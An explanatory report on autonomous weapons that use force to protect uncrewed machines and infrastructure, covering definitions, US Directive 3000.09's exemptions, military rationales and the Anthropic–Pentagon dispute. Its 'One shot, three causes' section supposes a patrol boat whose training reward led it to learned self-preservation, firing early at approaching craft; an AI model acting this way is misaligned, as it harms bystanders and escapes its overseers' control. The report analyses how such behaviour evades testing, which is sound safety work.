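# Autonomous military robots and the use of force to protect machines and their infrastructure

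## What it means for a military machine to protect itself

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the recent boom in artificial intelligence. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) include in the category missiles that home in on radar transmitters, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades.

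Many of these weapons fire to defend something, usually a ship, vehicle or base with people in it. Armed forces also put weapons on uncrewed vehicles, vessels and aircraft, where an attack may threaten only a machine. If machines used force on a large scale to protect themselves or their radio relays and depots, a clash could start or grow without any government wanting it. It is hard to judge whether this is happening, because people use "self-protection" to mean several different things.

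### The steps of an engagement

When a small craft approaches an uncrewed armed patrol boat at speed, several steps come before the boat's gun fires. The radar detects an echo, and software tracks the craft by using successive echoes to work out its course and speed. A person or a program then classifies the contact as a fishing boat, a coastguard launch or an attacker, decides whether to shoot, and if so fires the gun. The last step is to assess whether the shot stopped the craft or the gun needs to fire again.

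Military writers call this sequence the kill chain. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security commentary, lists only three steps (identify, track, engage), but the longer list makes it easier to see where in the sequence the person is involved.

| Type of weapon | What the person does | If the radio link fails before the shot |
|---|---|---|
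| Remotely controlled | Classifies, decides and fires from a distance; software may help to detect and track | The boat cannot fire |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets; software may do the rest | The boat can finish an engagement that the operator has begun, but cannot start on a new target |
| Operator-supervised | Activates the weapon, watches it run through every step, and can stop it | The boat can go on firing with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it cease fire on losing contact |
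| Fully autonomous, unsupervised | Activates the weapon and sets its limits beforehand | Nothing changes |

The categories in the lower three rows come from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which issued its Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile may steer itself to impact and still be semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target. Many attack drones similarly use terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch, usually to a target a person has chosen.

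The directive, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, while the primer treats the two as separate classes. The directive's classification is more sensible because software selects the target in both cases, and the supervisor adds only a veto. The value of that veto depends on how much time the supervisor has to use it. If the gun fires two seconds after the software has classified the approaching craft, the supervisor has little chance to intervene.

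The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous is less clear because the phrase "specific target group" is ambiguous. The Pentagon's examples are a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one across the area. On the patrol boat, an operator who marks three approaching craft on a screen has selected a group, but one who switches on a rule against any fast craft within a kilometre has only described a class, and the software selects the targets.

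### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Outside official documents, most people describe human control over a weapon in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must act before the weapon fires, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither once the weapon is active. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

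The match is only rough because the phrases don't refer to a particular step of the engagement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, US targeting doctrine describes "in the loop" systems as those in which a human initiates actions. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which is a much looser standard. A commander who switches on the patrol boat's gun in the morning has made a critical operational decision, and every shot for the rest of the day could be automatic. The official also made the much more specific claim that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

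Commercial language adds to the confusion. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". But Just Security reports that its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator "in the loop". The drone can apparently complete the whole sequence alone, but procedure requires the operator's decision. So nobody can determine a weapon's autonomy from its hardware. A change to a standing order or a software setting could move the patrol boat to a different row of the table overnight.

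### Why states have no settled definition

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a text, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes. The parties want different things from a definition because any later rules won't cover weapons that fall outside it.

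Britain's defence ministry, for example, used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood observe that this bar was high enough for the ministry to declare that it had no such weapons and planned none. They also criticise a definition by the scholars Taddeo and Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states and may be able to change the rules it runs on. They argue that a weapon that rewrote its rules in the field could hardly pass a legal review, so adopting the definition would settle whether autonomous weapons are legal before anyone has debated it. This objection is somewhat overstated, because any tracking program changes its internal states, and Taddeo and Blanchard's definition does not require a weapon to be able to change its rules.

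Diplomats debated the word "lethal" at length. One objection, reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, was that killing is an effect of a weapon rather than a feature of it, and that an autonomous weapon may only wreck equipment. The compromise in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's group of governmental experts, kept the word but added that a system is not excluded from the category because it can be used merely to damage objects. This matters when machines shoot at machines, because a patrol boat's gun that sinks an empty drone could still count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the draft, even though it killed nobody.

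In September 2026 the group reached consensus on what its chair called a "working characterization". In the wording that Lundgren and Wood quote, it covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. On this reading, a purely defensive gun is not exempt. The chair also distinguished a specific group, such as a formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified, from a class of targets within which the system selects. The rule against any fast craft within a kilometre plainly describes a class.

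The chair judges a weapon's autonomy by its capability, while Just Security holds that autonomy depends partly on the choice to let the weapon act alone. If an operator approved every shot, Altius drones would be semi-autonomous by Just Security's definition but might well count as autonomous under the chair's test.

Few were fully satisfied with the outcome. Lundgren and Wood find the wording far too broad. They argue that it would cover systems that engage only equipment, because debris from an intercepted drone can fall on a town and kill people. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Anews reported that the review conference in November gave the experts two more years and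 left open whether their text will ever be binding. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 statement that international forums have no agreed definition is therefore out of date, but the new definition is provisional. The American definitions may also change, because a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days.

### One shot, three causes

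None of these definitions addresses why a weapon fires. Suppose investigators have only a video of the patrol boat, which shows a craft approaching and the gun firing. At least three different sequences of events could explain the same footage.

In one of them the boat is escorting a ship with a crew, and its software fires on craft that come too close to that ship. This is site and platform defence, meaning automatic fire to protect a base, ship or vehicle, as its designers intended. If the craft were an attacker and the gun did not fire, sailors might die. The officer who activated the gun and the people who set its criteria are responsible for its use. The officer also has the right and duty of unit self-defence, which is to respond to an actual or imminent attack on the unit. If the craft turns out to have been a fishing boat, the remedy is to change the criteria and the supervision,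 through a smaller zone, a warning shot, a better classifier or more time for the veto.

The boat could also patrol alone, far from any friendly crew, with a software rule to fire on anyone who tries to ram or seize it. This is defence of uncrewed systems, which means using force to protect equipment when no person aboard or nearby is in danger. The rule protects a costly hull, its sensors and perhaps codes that an enemy could extract. Losing them may be serious, but whoever approved the rule weighed that loss against the lives of the people in the other craft and is responsible for that decision. The remedy is to change the rule so that the boat withdraws, wipes its memory or scuttles itself.

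At least one government has tried to ensure that such rules remain permissible. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated at the 4 September session that it understands the agreed text does not rule out autonomous functions "for self-protection and navigation" within mission parameters that a human has authorised. The delegate did not say whether self-protection meant gunfire or only evasion and decoys.

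In the remaining history the boat is alone again, but it has no rule about protecting itself. Its engineers trained the control software in simulation and raised its score for every hour of patrol completed. A sunken boat could not add to its score, so training strengthened whatever behaviour kept the boat afloat, including firing early at anything that came near. Learned self-preservation is behaviour like this, which keeps a system running and arises from training or from pursuing a goal, without an explicit instruction. It requires no fear or wish to live. "Learned" means only that training adjusted the numbers inside the software until the behaviour became likely. If the engineers had included a bonus for survival in the score, the case would be closer to defence of uncrewed systems, because someone would have chosen survival as an aim.

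Nobody ordered that shot, and perhaps nobody foresaw it, but people are still responsible for it. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contains the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and in practice it would fall on whoever chose the score, tested the software and accepted it into service. Correcting the behaviour is harder than assigning responsibility, since there is no line of code to delete. Engineers would have to retrain the software with a different score, or add a lock outside the software that keeps the gun from firing without an operator's signal, and then test the boat again.

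Existing safeguards only partly cover this case. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. The December draft called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. Both provisions address changes to a system, so neither would apply to behavior the system learned in the simulator before delivery and kept unchanged afterwards. Testers would have to think to look for that behavior, and catch it, in the ordinary tests before fielding.

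Investigators with access to the software could tell the histories apart by changing one thing at a time in a simulator. The escort boat should hold its fire when the ship is removed, because it has nothing left to defend, and the boat with a self-defence rule should hold its fire when that rule is removed. If a boat keeps shooting with neither ship nor rule, its training may be the cause, though a faulty sensor could produce the same result. Investigators would still need to show that the firing rises and falls with the danger to the boat.

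In actual incidents, protecting equipment may be hard to separate from protecting people. An attack on an uncrewed escort can be the start of an attack on the crewed ship behind it. Whether defending the escort also protects people then depends on distance and on what the attacker intended to do next.

### Infrastructure and physical force

Supporting infrastructure is everything outside a machine that it needs to work, including control posts, radio relays, power, depots, satellites and data centres. The same distinctions apply to it, based on whether people are in danger. An automatic gun at a control post full of operators is site and platform defence, while the same gun at an unattended relay mast protects only equipment.

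Force here means physical force, such as bullets, missiles, explosions and collisions. Lundgren and Wood think that limit is too narrow for a general definition of autonomous weapons because jamming and cyberattacks are central to drone warfare, which is a fair point about definitions. The US directive, however, excludes cyber capabilities. The danger that machines might start or widen a shooting war depends on their physical acts. A program that locks an intruder out of a data centre is a matter of computer security, but the intrusion becomes relevant here if a machine responds to it by opening fire.

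Official documents, battlefield reports, service and accident records, theory, war games and laboratory tests give very different views of this subject, and few of their authors had these distinctions in mind. For each source, we need to ask what the force was meant to protect and whether a person had decided that the machine should protect it.

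## The reasons militaries give for letting machines decide

In April 2026 the US armed forces revised their joint targeting doctrine, the manual for deciding what to fire at, without announcing the change. The newest public version dates from 2018, but Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text and described it in June in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. According to the new text, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

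Officials, and analysts who share their aims, usually give six reasons for handing decisions to machines: speed, rivalry, the enemy's ability to jam radio links, a shortage of operators for so many drones, the chance to send machines into danger in place of soldiers, and low cost. Official statements are fair evidence of motive, although officials prefer reasons that sound good in public. For each reason, it matters whether the machine must select the target or could do just as well by steering itself to one chosen by a person. It also matters whether the reason still holds when the target is a human being.

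According to Bloomberg, the doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and of over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and it leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is about the present, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine, which is about the future. But Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop, although senior leaders sometimes talk as if it did. Horowitz worked in the office that rewrote the directive.

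### Speed

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at a constant 300 metres a second. If the ship's radar picks it up at 20 km, the crew has about 67 seconds before impact. If the radar doesn't pick it up until 1.5 km, the crew has 5 seconds. Defenders who spot a small drone 400 metres away, approaching at 40 metres a second, have 10 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. The defending shot needs time to reach the attacker, and it has to hit far enough away that the wreckage doesn't strike the ship anyway. Let *D* be the distance at which the sensor picks up the attacker, *r* the closest distance at which the defender can afford to hit it, *v* the attacker's speed and *u* the speed of the defending shot. The time left to track, classify and decide is then

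(*D* − *r*) / *v* − *r* / *u*

The table applies this formula to the three cases. The values for *r* and *u* are illustrative assumptions, as is the five seconds one operator takes to confirm each target. Five seconds is quick, and it assumes that software has already tracked the target.

| Attacker | Seen at (*D*) | Closest safe hit (*r*) | Speed of defending shot (*u*) | Time to impact | Time left to decide | Attackers one operator can approve |
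|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, 300 m/s | 20 km | 5 km | 900 m/s | 67 s | 44 s | 8 |
| Missile, 300 m/s | 1.5 km | 500 m | 1,000 m/s | 5 s | 2.8 s | 0 |
| Small drone, 40 m/s | 400 m | 100 m | 1,000 m/s | 10 s | 7.4 s | 1 |

The case for automatic fire depends on how late the defenders see an attack and how many attackers there are. An operator can deal with a missile, or even a small salvo, seen at 20 km, but nobody can approve a shot in time at a missile first seen at 1.5 km. An operator can also manage a single drone, but if ten arrive together, the operator approves a shot at one and the other nine get through.

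Militaries already have defensive weapons that can engage targets automatically. Horowitz describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships at short range. A person normally controls it directly, and switches on an automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief essay on the Ukrainian front, reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each intercept. It argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting the machine fire under rules set beforehand.

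In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, gives the example of having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. That is longer than any of the times in the table, and enough for a person to authorise a shot at a single missile. Michael makes a better argument when he says that a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI might have to separate the missile from decoys and choose a weapon to suit its trajectory. That is a good reason to let software classify the objects, but a person could still give the order to engage, at least if the missiles did not come in a barrage.

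The argument from speed is much weaker when the target is a person. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes almost four and a half minutes to cover 400 metres. A crewed boat doing 40 knots needs about 49 seconds to cross the last kilometre to an armed patrol boat. Approach time matters less when a person has a rifle or an anti-tank missile and can attack from a distance without warning. But people also take longer to classify. A missile has nobody aboard, and few harmless things fly at a ship that fast, though a crewed aircraft could be mistaken for one. A person may be a civilian, wounded, or trying to surrender. Horowitz, who favours more autonomy, finds it easier to imagine proving a weapon accurate against ships or planes than against individual humans.

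The argument from speed supports automatic fire at missiles and drones in the last seconds of an attack. The doctrine's appeal to "the speed of future warfare" is much broader, because targeting also covers depots, headquarters and troops that will still be there in an hour.

### Lost links

Most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on a continuous radio link to an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link a "tether". Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most such machines then crash or drift off course. Horowitz likewise argues that the Ukraine war has made AI-enabled weapons necessary because jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones.

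Jamming is not much of an argument for automatic guns on ships and bases, whose operators sit nearby and can use a cable. It does help to explain terminal guidance, which lets an attack drone finish its flight after the link fails, but which doesn't usually require the machine to select the target. (How often such drones hit under jamming is a matter for the battlefield evidence.)

Militaries have a reason to let a weapon select its own target when it has to search beyond its operator's reach. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile launched where communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which then looks for a target by itself and can't be called back. He is comfortable with this because the targets are aircraft and people have made the decisions before launch. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to envision the "cleaner"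 the battlefield is. He thinks an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight because it could meet so many different situations and targets.

If an uncrewed patrol boat far out at sea has lost its link when an unknown craft comes alongside, its operator cannot authorise it to shoot. Its owners have to decide beforehand whether it should hold fire, flee, or defend itself. Of the six reasons, lost links lead most directly to the defence of uncrewed systems. They explain why the operator cannot decide at that moment, but they do not explain why protecting the boat would justify killing people.

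### Too few operators

A strike by an uncrewed drone still takes several people. According to CSIS, a typical Russian or Ukrainian mission needs a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. That is three to six people for one small drone to hit one target, so a thousand simultaneous strikes at this rate would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. Ukraine can't spare them, as its frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some are at 30 per cent, according to The Cipher Brief.

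But only one of those four jobs is deciding whether to engage. Software that flies and navigates the drone could save most of the labour while leaving that decision to the commander. The shortage is therefore a strong reason to automate flight, but a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target.

The number of potential targets can still overwhelm a commander. The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Humans validate the targets, and the program does not fire anything. One person reviewing all 12,000 without sleep would have about 50 seconds for each, while ten people on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes. Extra staff or a stricter filter solves the problem here, unlike with the missile at 1.5 km. If an army provides neither, its officers may approve whatever the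 software shows them. The Cipher Brief calls this rubber-stamping and recommends treating approval rates close to 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign.

### Soldiers out of danger

Drone crews have become targets themselves. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week while an elite Russian drone unit was hunting them. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours. CSIS cites an F-15E that the US lost over Iran in April 2026. The search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

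Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". According to The Cipher Brief, the near-term aim is to let drone operators work from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate objective is full autonomy. Working remotely would already take operators out of the trenches, so their safety is mainly a reason to move them farther away. It is a reason for autonomy only where no reliable link can connect them to their drones at that distance.

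It also changes the case for automatic defence. Michael's other favourite scenario is a base at night where soldiers sleep while a laser shoots down drones automatically. "Who could oppose" that, he asked, and few people would, because the laser protects the sleeping soldiers. If robots take over the base and the soldiers leave, the same laser protects only equipment. As armies move people out of danger, they lose the best justification for letting a gun fire without human approval. A general could reply that a robot holding a trench protects the infantry behind it, and that will sometimes be true, as with the uncrewed escort.

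### Cost

Attack drones can cost as little as $400 each, The Cipher Brief reports, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion for them in 2025, enough to buy seven million at that price. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. A defender whose interceptors cost far more than the drones they destroy loses money on every hit. Pentagon officials call this comparison of costs the cost exchange, and they want it to favor their side.

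Low prices favor autonomy indirectly, by adding to the shortage of operators. A person can fly a $400 drone, but a country that buys drones by the million runs out of people to fly them.

The cost argument is reversed for machines that defend themselves. Militaries have little reason to equip a $400 drone for self-defense when they expect to lose it anyway. The reason becomes stronger as the machine's price rises, and as the value of what an enemy could learn by capturing it increases. Expensive boats and aircraft are therefore more likely to be equipped this way than the drone swarms featured in budget speeches.

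### Fear of rivals

The last reason militaries give for letting machines decide is that their rivals will do it first. SecurityWeek reports that Michael wants armed drone swarms, underwater vehicles and other machines to have greater autonomy so that the US can compete with rivals such as China, which could give its own machines more autonomy. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement.

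CSIS's evidence on this point is inconsistent. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, and that Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. Later in the paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps they mean an early and imperfect version. But the argument's urgency depends on the claim about Russia, and readers can't tell from the paper whether Russia has achieved full autonomy or is still trying to.

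A military can't decide what to build from fear of a rival alone, even if the fear is well founded. If autonomy makes the rival's attacks faster, the defender needs automatic interception because people would react too slowly. If it lets the rival launch more drones at once, the problem is the number of operators. Rivalry makes the other reasons for autonomy more urgent but doesn't add a separate military purpose. It also sets no limit on what machines may attack, since it would justify automated attacks on people as readily as on missiles, as long as the other side seemed ready to make them.

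These accounts of China and Russia are American, so they are good evidence of American worries but poor evidence of why either country might want autonomous weapons. Israel's motives also cannot be inferred from America's or Ukraine's. Britain used to claim that it had no autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the claim is little evidence of its aims.

### A command for autonomous warfare

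On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would spread drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He was referring to the time the Pentagon takes to buy and modify equipment, not the time a gunner has to react. He also asked for "both quality and quantity", meaning expensive weapons alongside masses of cheap ones. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt.

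The preparatory effort is Project Agincourt, named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the dates set in their 30 November memo. They are to confer with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange".

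The command may not exist by then. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in statute. According to the National Law Review, however, the president may create one under existing law, as Donald Trump did when he re-established Space Command in 2019, but must notify Congress within 60 days. The commander would need Senate confirmation in any case, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has included a similar command in its version of the annual defence bill, but only the Senate's text contains the provision. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in the final bill was doubtful. As a fallback, West and Strasiser propose that the defence secretary delegate powers he already has.

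Congress also has reservations about the funding. The administration asked for $53.6 billion through a special budget procedure to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's regular spending bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

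The plans and the budget cannot show which weapons are in the field. Despite its name, the command would oversee remotely controlled drones as well as autonomous ones, so a larger budget could pay for many machines that never select a target. The acting army secretary has ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, the National Law Review reports, but the order shows only what the army's leaders want. The April doctrine is even weaker evidence, because its chapter on autonomy is about the future. To know what is in the field, one would need to count the weapons in service and find out which of them can select targets and whether commanders switch that function on.

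### The objection that AI is too unreliable

All six reasons assume that the machine works. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, denied this in February 2026 and lost its place in the Pentagon as a result. The Pentagon was already running Claude on its classified networks and wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

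*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. Amodei, the company's chief executive, does not object to them in principle. He calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and says that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he holds that today's frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and cannot match the judgement of trained troops, and that proper guardrails don't exist. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department did not accept.

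The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to "develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He objected instead to companies controlling military decisions. The department "will not let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, he wrote in a post quoted by Salcedo (2026) in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military, and that his two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

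Michael says that during the talks he raised the hypersonic missile and drone swarm scenarios with Anthropic, and the company offered an exception for each. This did not satisfy him, because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. He also told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had suggested he call whenever he needed another exception, a claim the company has called "patently false". If Michael is right about the exceptions, the two sides were close to agreement on automatic defence against objects. Both scenarios involve missiles and drones, so neither is a reason to let a machine select people as targets.

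Amodei's objection concerns general AI models, so it doesn't cover the Phalanx, which worked for decades before these existed. His statement contains no error rates or test results, so readers have to take his word for it. Anthropic is well placed to know the faults of the model it makes, but it also has a reputation to protect.

The objection is still serious where people are concerned, because harmless people usually far outnumber attackers. Suppose 1,000 craft approach the patrol boat in a season, and ten are attackers. Software that classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly would fire on nearly all of the ten attackers and about ten of the 990 harmless craft, so half of the craft it fired on would be harmless. A gun that reacts only to objects flying at a warship at 300 metres a second in wartime encounters far fewer harmless ones, so the same error rate does much less harm. Human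 operators also make mistakes, particularly when exhausted, and a fair test would compare the machine with them rather than with perfection. Neither side published such a comparison during the dispute.

In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* has since quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products.

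Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

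By this stage both sides were calling the model unreliable, Amodei because it might attack the wrong target and the Pentagon because it might refuse an order. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court found it reasonable to fear that such a refusal could lead to deaths during a battle. Neither ruling depended on how often a model would mistake a bystander for an attacker.

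## What written rules allow a machine to defend

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets how much approval each weapon needs. It does not ban any of them, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said when the revised version came out in January 2023, Breaking Defense reported. Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Exempt weapons go through the ordinary purchasing procedures. The exemptions therefore show what the Pentagon thinks a machine can defend without special scrutiny, and in 2023 it added uncrewed craft to that list.

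### Crewed sites and ships in 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person picks, and weapons that only jam or otherwise disable equipment without physical force. It also exempted human-supervised autonomous weapons that "select and engage targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets", if they were intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks" on "manned installations" or "manned platforms". A missile that appears 1.5 km from a ship is a time-critical attack, and ten drones arriving together would saturate a single operator. The exemption for supervised weapons thus covered the two situations in which the argument from speed is strongest, but only where people were in danger.

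The bar on selecting humans as targets applied only to weapons using this exemption. The senior officials could still approve a weapon that selected people, or a gun that chose its own targets to protect an empty patrol boat.

The 2012 text also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft would not start selecting its own targets if communications failed. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence.

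### Uncrewed craft in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the exemption for crewed sites and platforms but limited it to "materiel targets", the military term for equipment. A new paragraph also exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he explains that the military can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's air and missile defence system, on an uncrewed vehicle without the senior approval this would previously have required. He also notes that a gun defending a crewed base no longer has to be at the base. The directive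 calls this "networked defense", and it means there may be nobody close enough to switch the gun off by hand.

The table applies both versions to some simple cases. In every row except the last, a person somewhere supervises the weapon and can stop it.

| What the weapon does | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the crewed ship it is mounted on against a salvo of missiles | Exempt | Exempt |
| Defends a staffed base against a salvo from a site some distance away | Senior review | Exempt |
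| Defends an uncrewed patrol boat against drones or other craft | Senior review | Exempt |
| Defends an unattended radio relay mast | Senior review | Senior review |
| Selects people as targets | Senior review | Senior review |
| Defends an uncrewed patrol boat with no operator able to stop it | Senior review | Senior review |

An autonomous weapon defending the relay mast still needs a review because the 2023 exemptions cover the defence of installations "with personnel" and of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, but not of installations without people. A data centre with a night shift counts as an installation with personnel. An automatic gun at a depot that only robots use would have to go to the senior officials for review, unless it was also defending a staffed base nearby.

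Scharre also noticed that a weapon that defends people is exempt only if it is for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks, while the new paragraph applies neither condition to a weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle. The patrol boat's gun could therefore be exempt even if it was meant to fire at a single slow craft that an operator had five minutes to examine. This is the wrong way round, because the best justification for automatic fire is that people will die if the gun waits for approval. The directive gives no reason for the difference, but perhaps the drafters thought the speed and number of attackers mattered less because an uncrewed boat might lose its link at any time.

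### The limits of the exemption

Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the rest of the directive. The armed services have to test them realistically and carry out a legal review, and operators must obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. Designers have to keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Officials must also record that the weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding.

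The weapon must also be operator-supervised, and it isn't clear what that means when the link fails. Breaking Defense concluded from the change on networked defence that a weapon may still fire when the network is down and nobody is on site. But the Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, the patrol boat's gun would have to cease fire on losing contact. A manufacturer could argue, though, that it designed the boat with a working stop button, and that an enemy's jamming doesn't change the design. The sentence that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, but it at least specified what a weapon must not do without a link.

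Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the exemption would make autonomous weapons "much easier" to use in general. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he told Breaking Defense. He gave the example of Spot, a four-legged robot, carrying supplies in enemy territory. Because someone might attack it, he argued, the army could give it an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and the robot could then fight tanks if it came near a formation of them.

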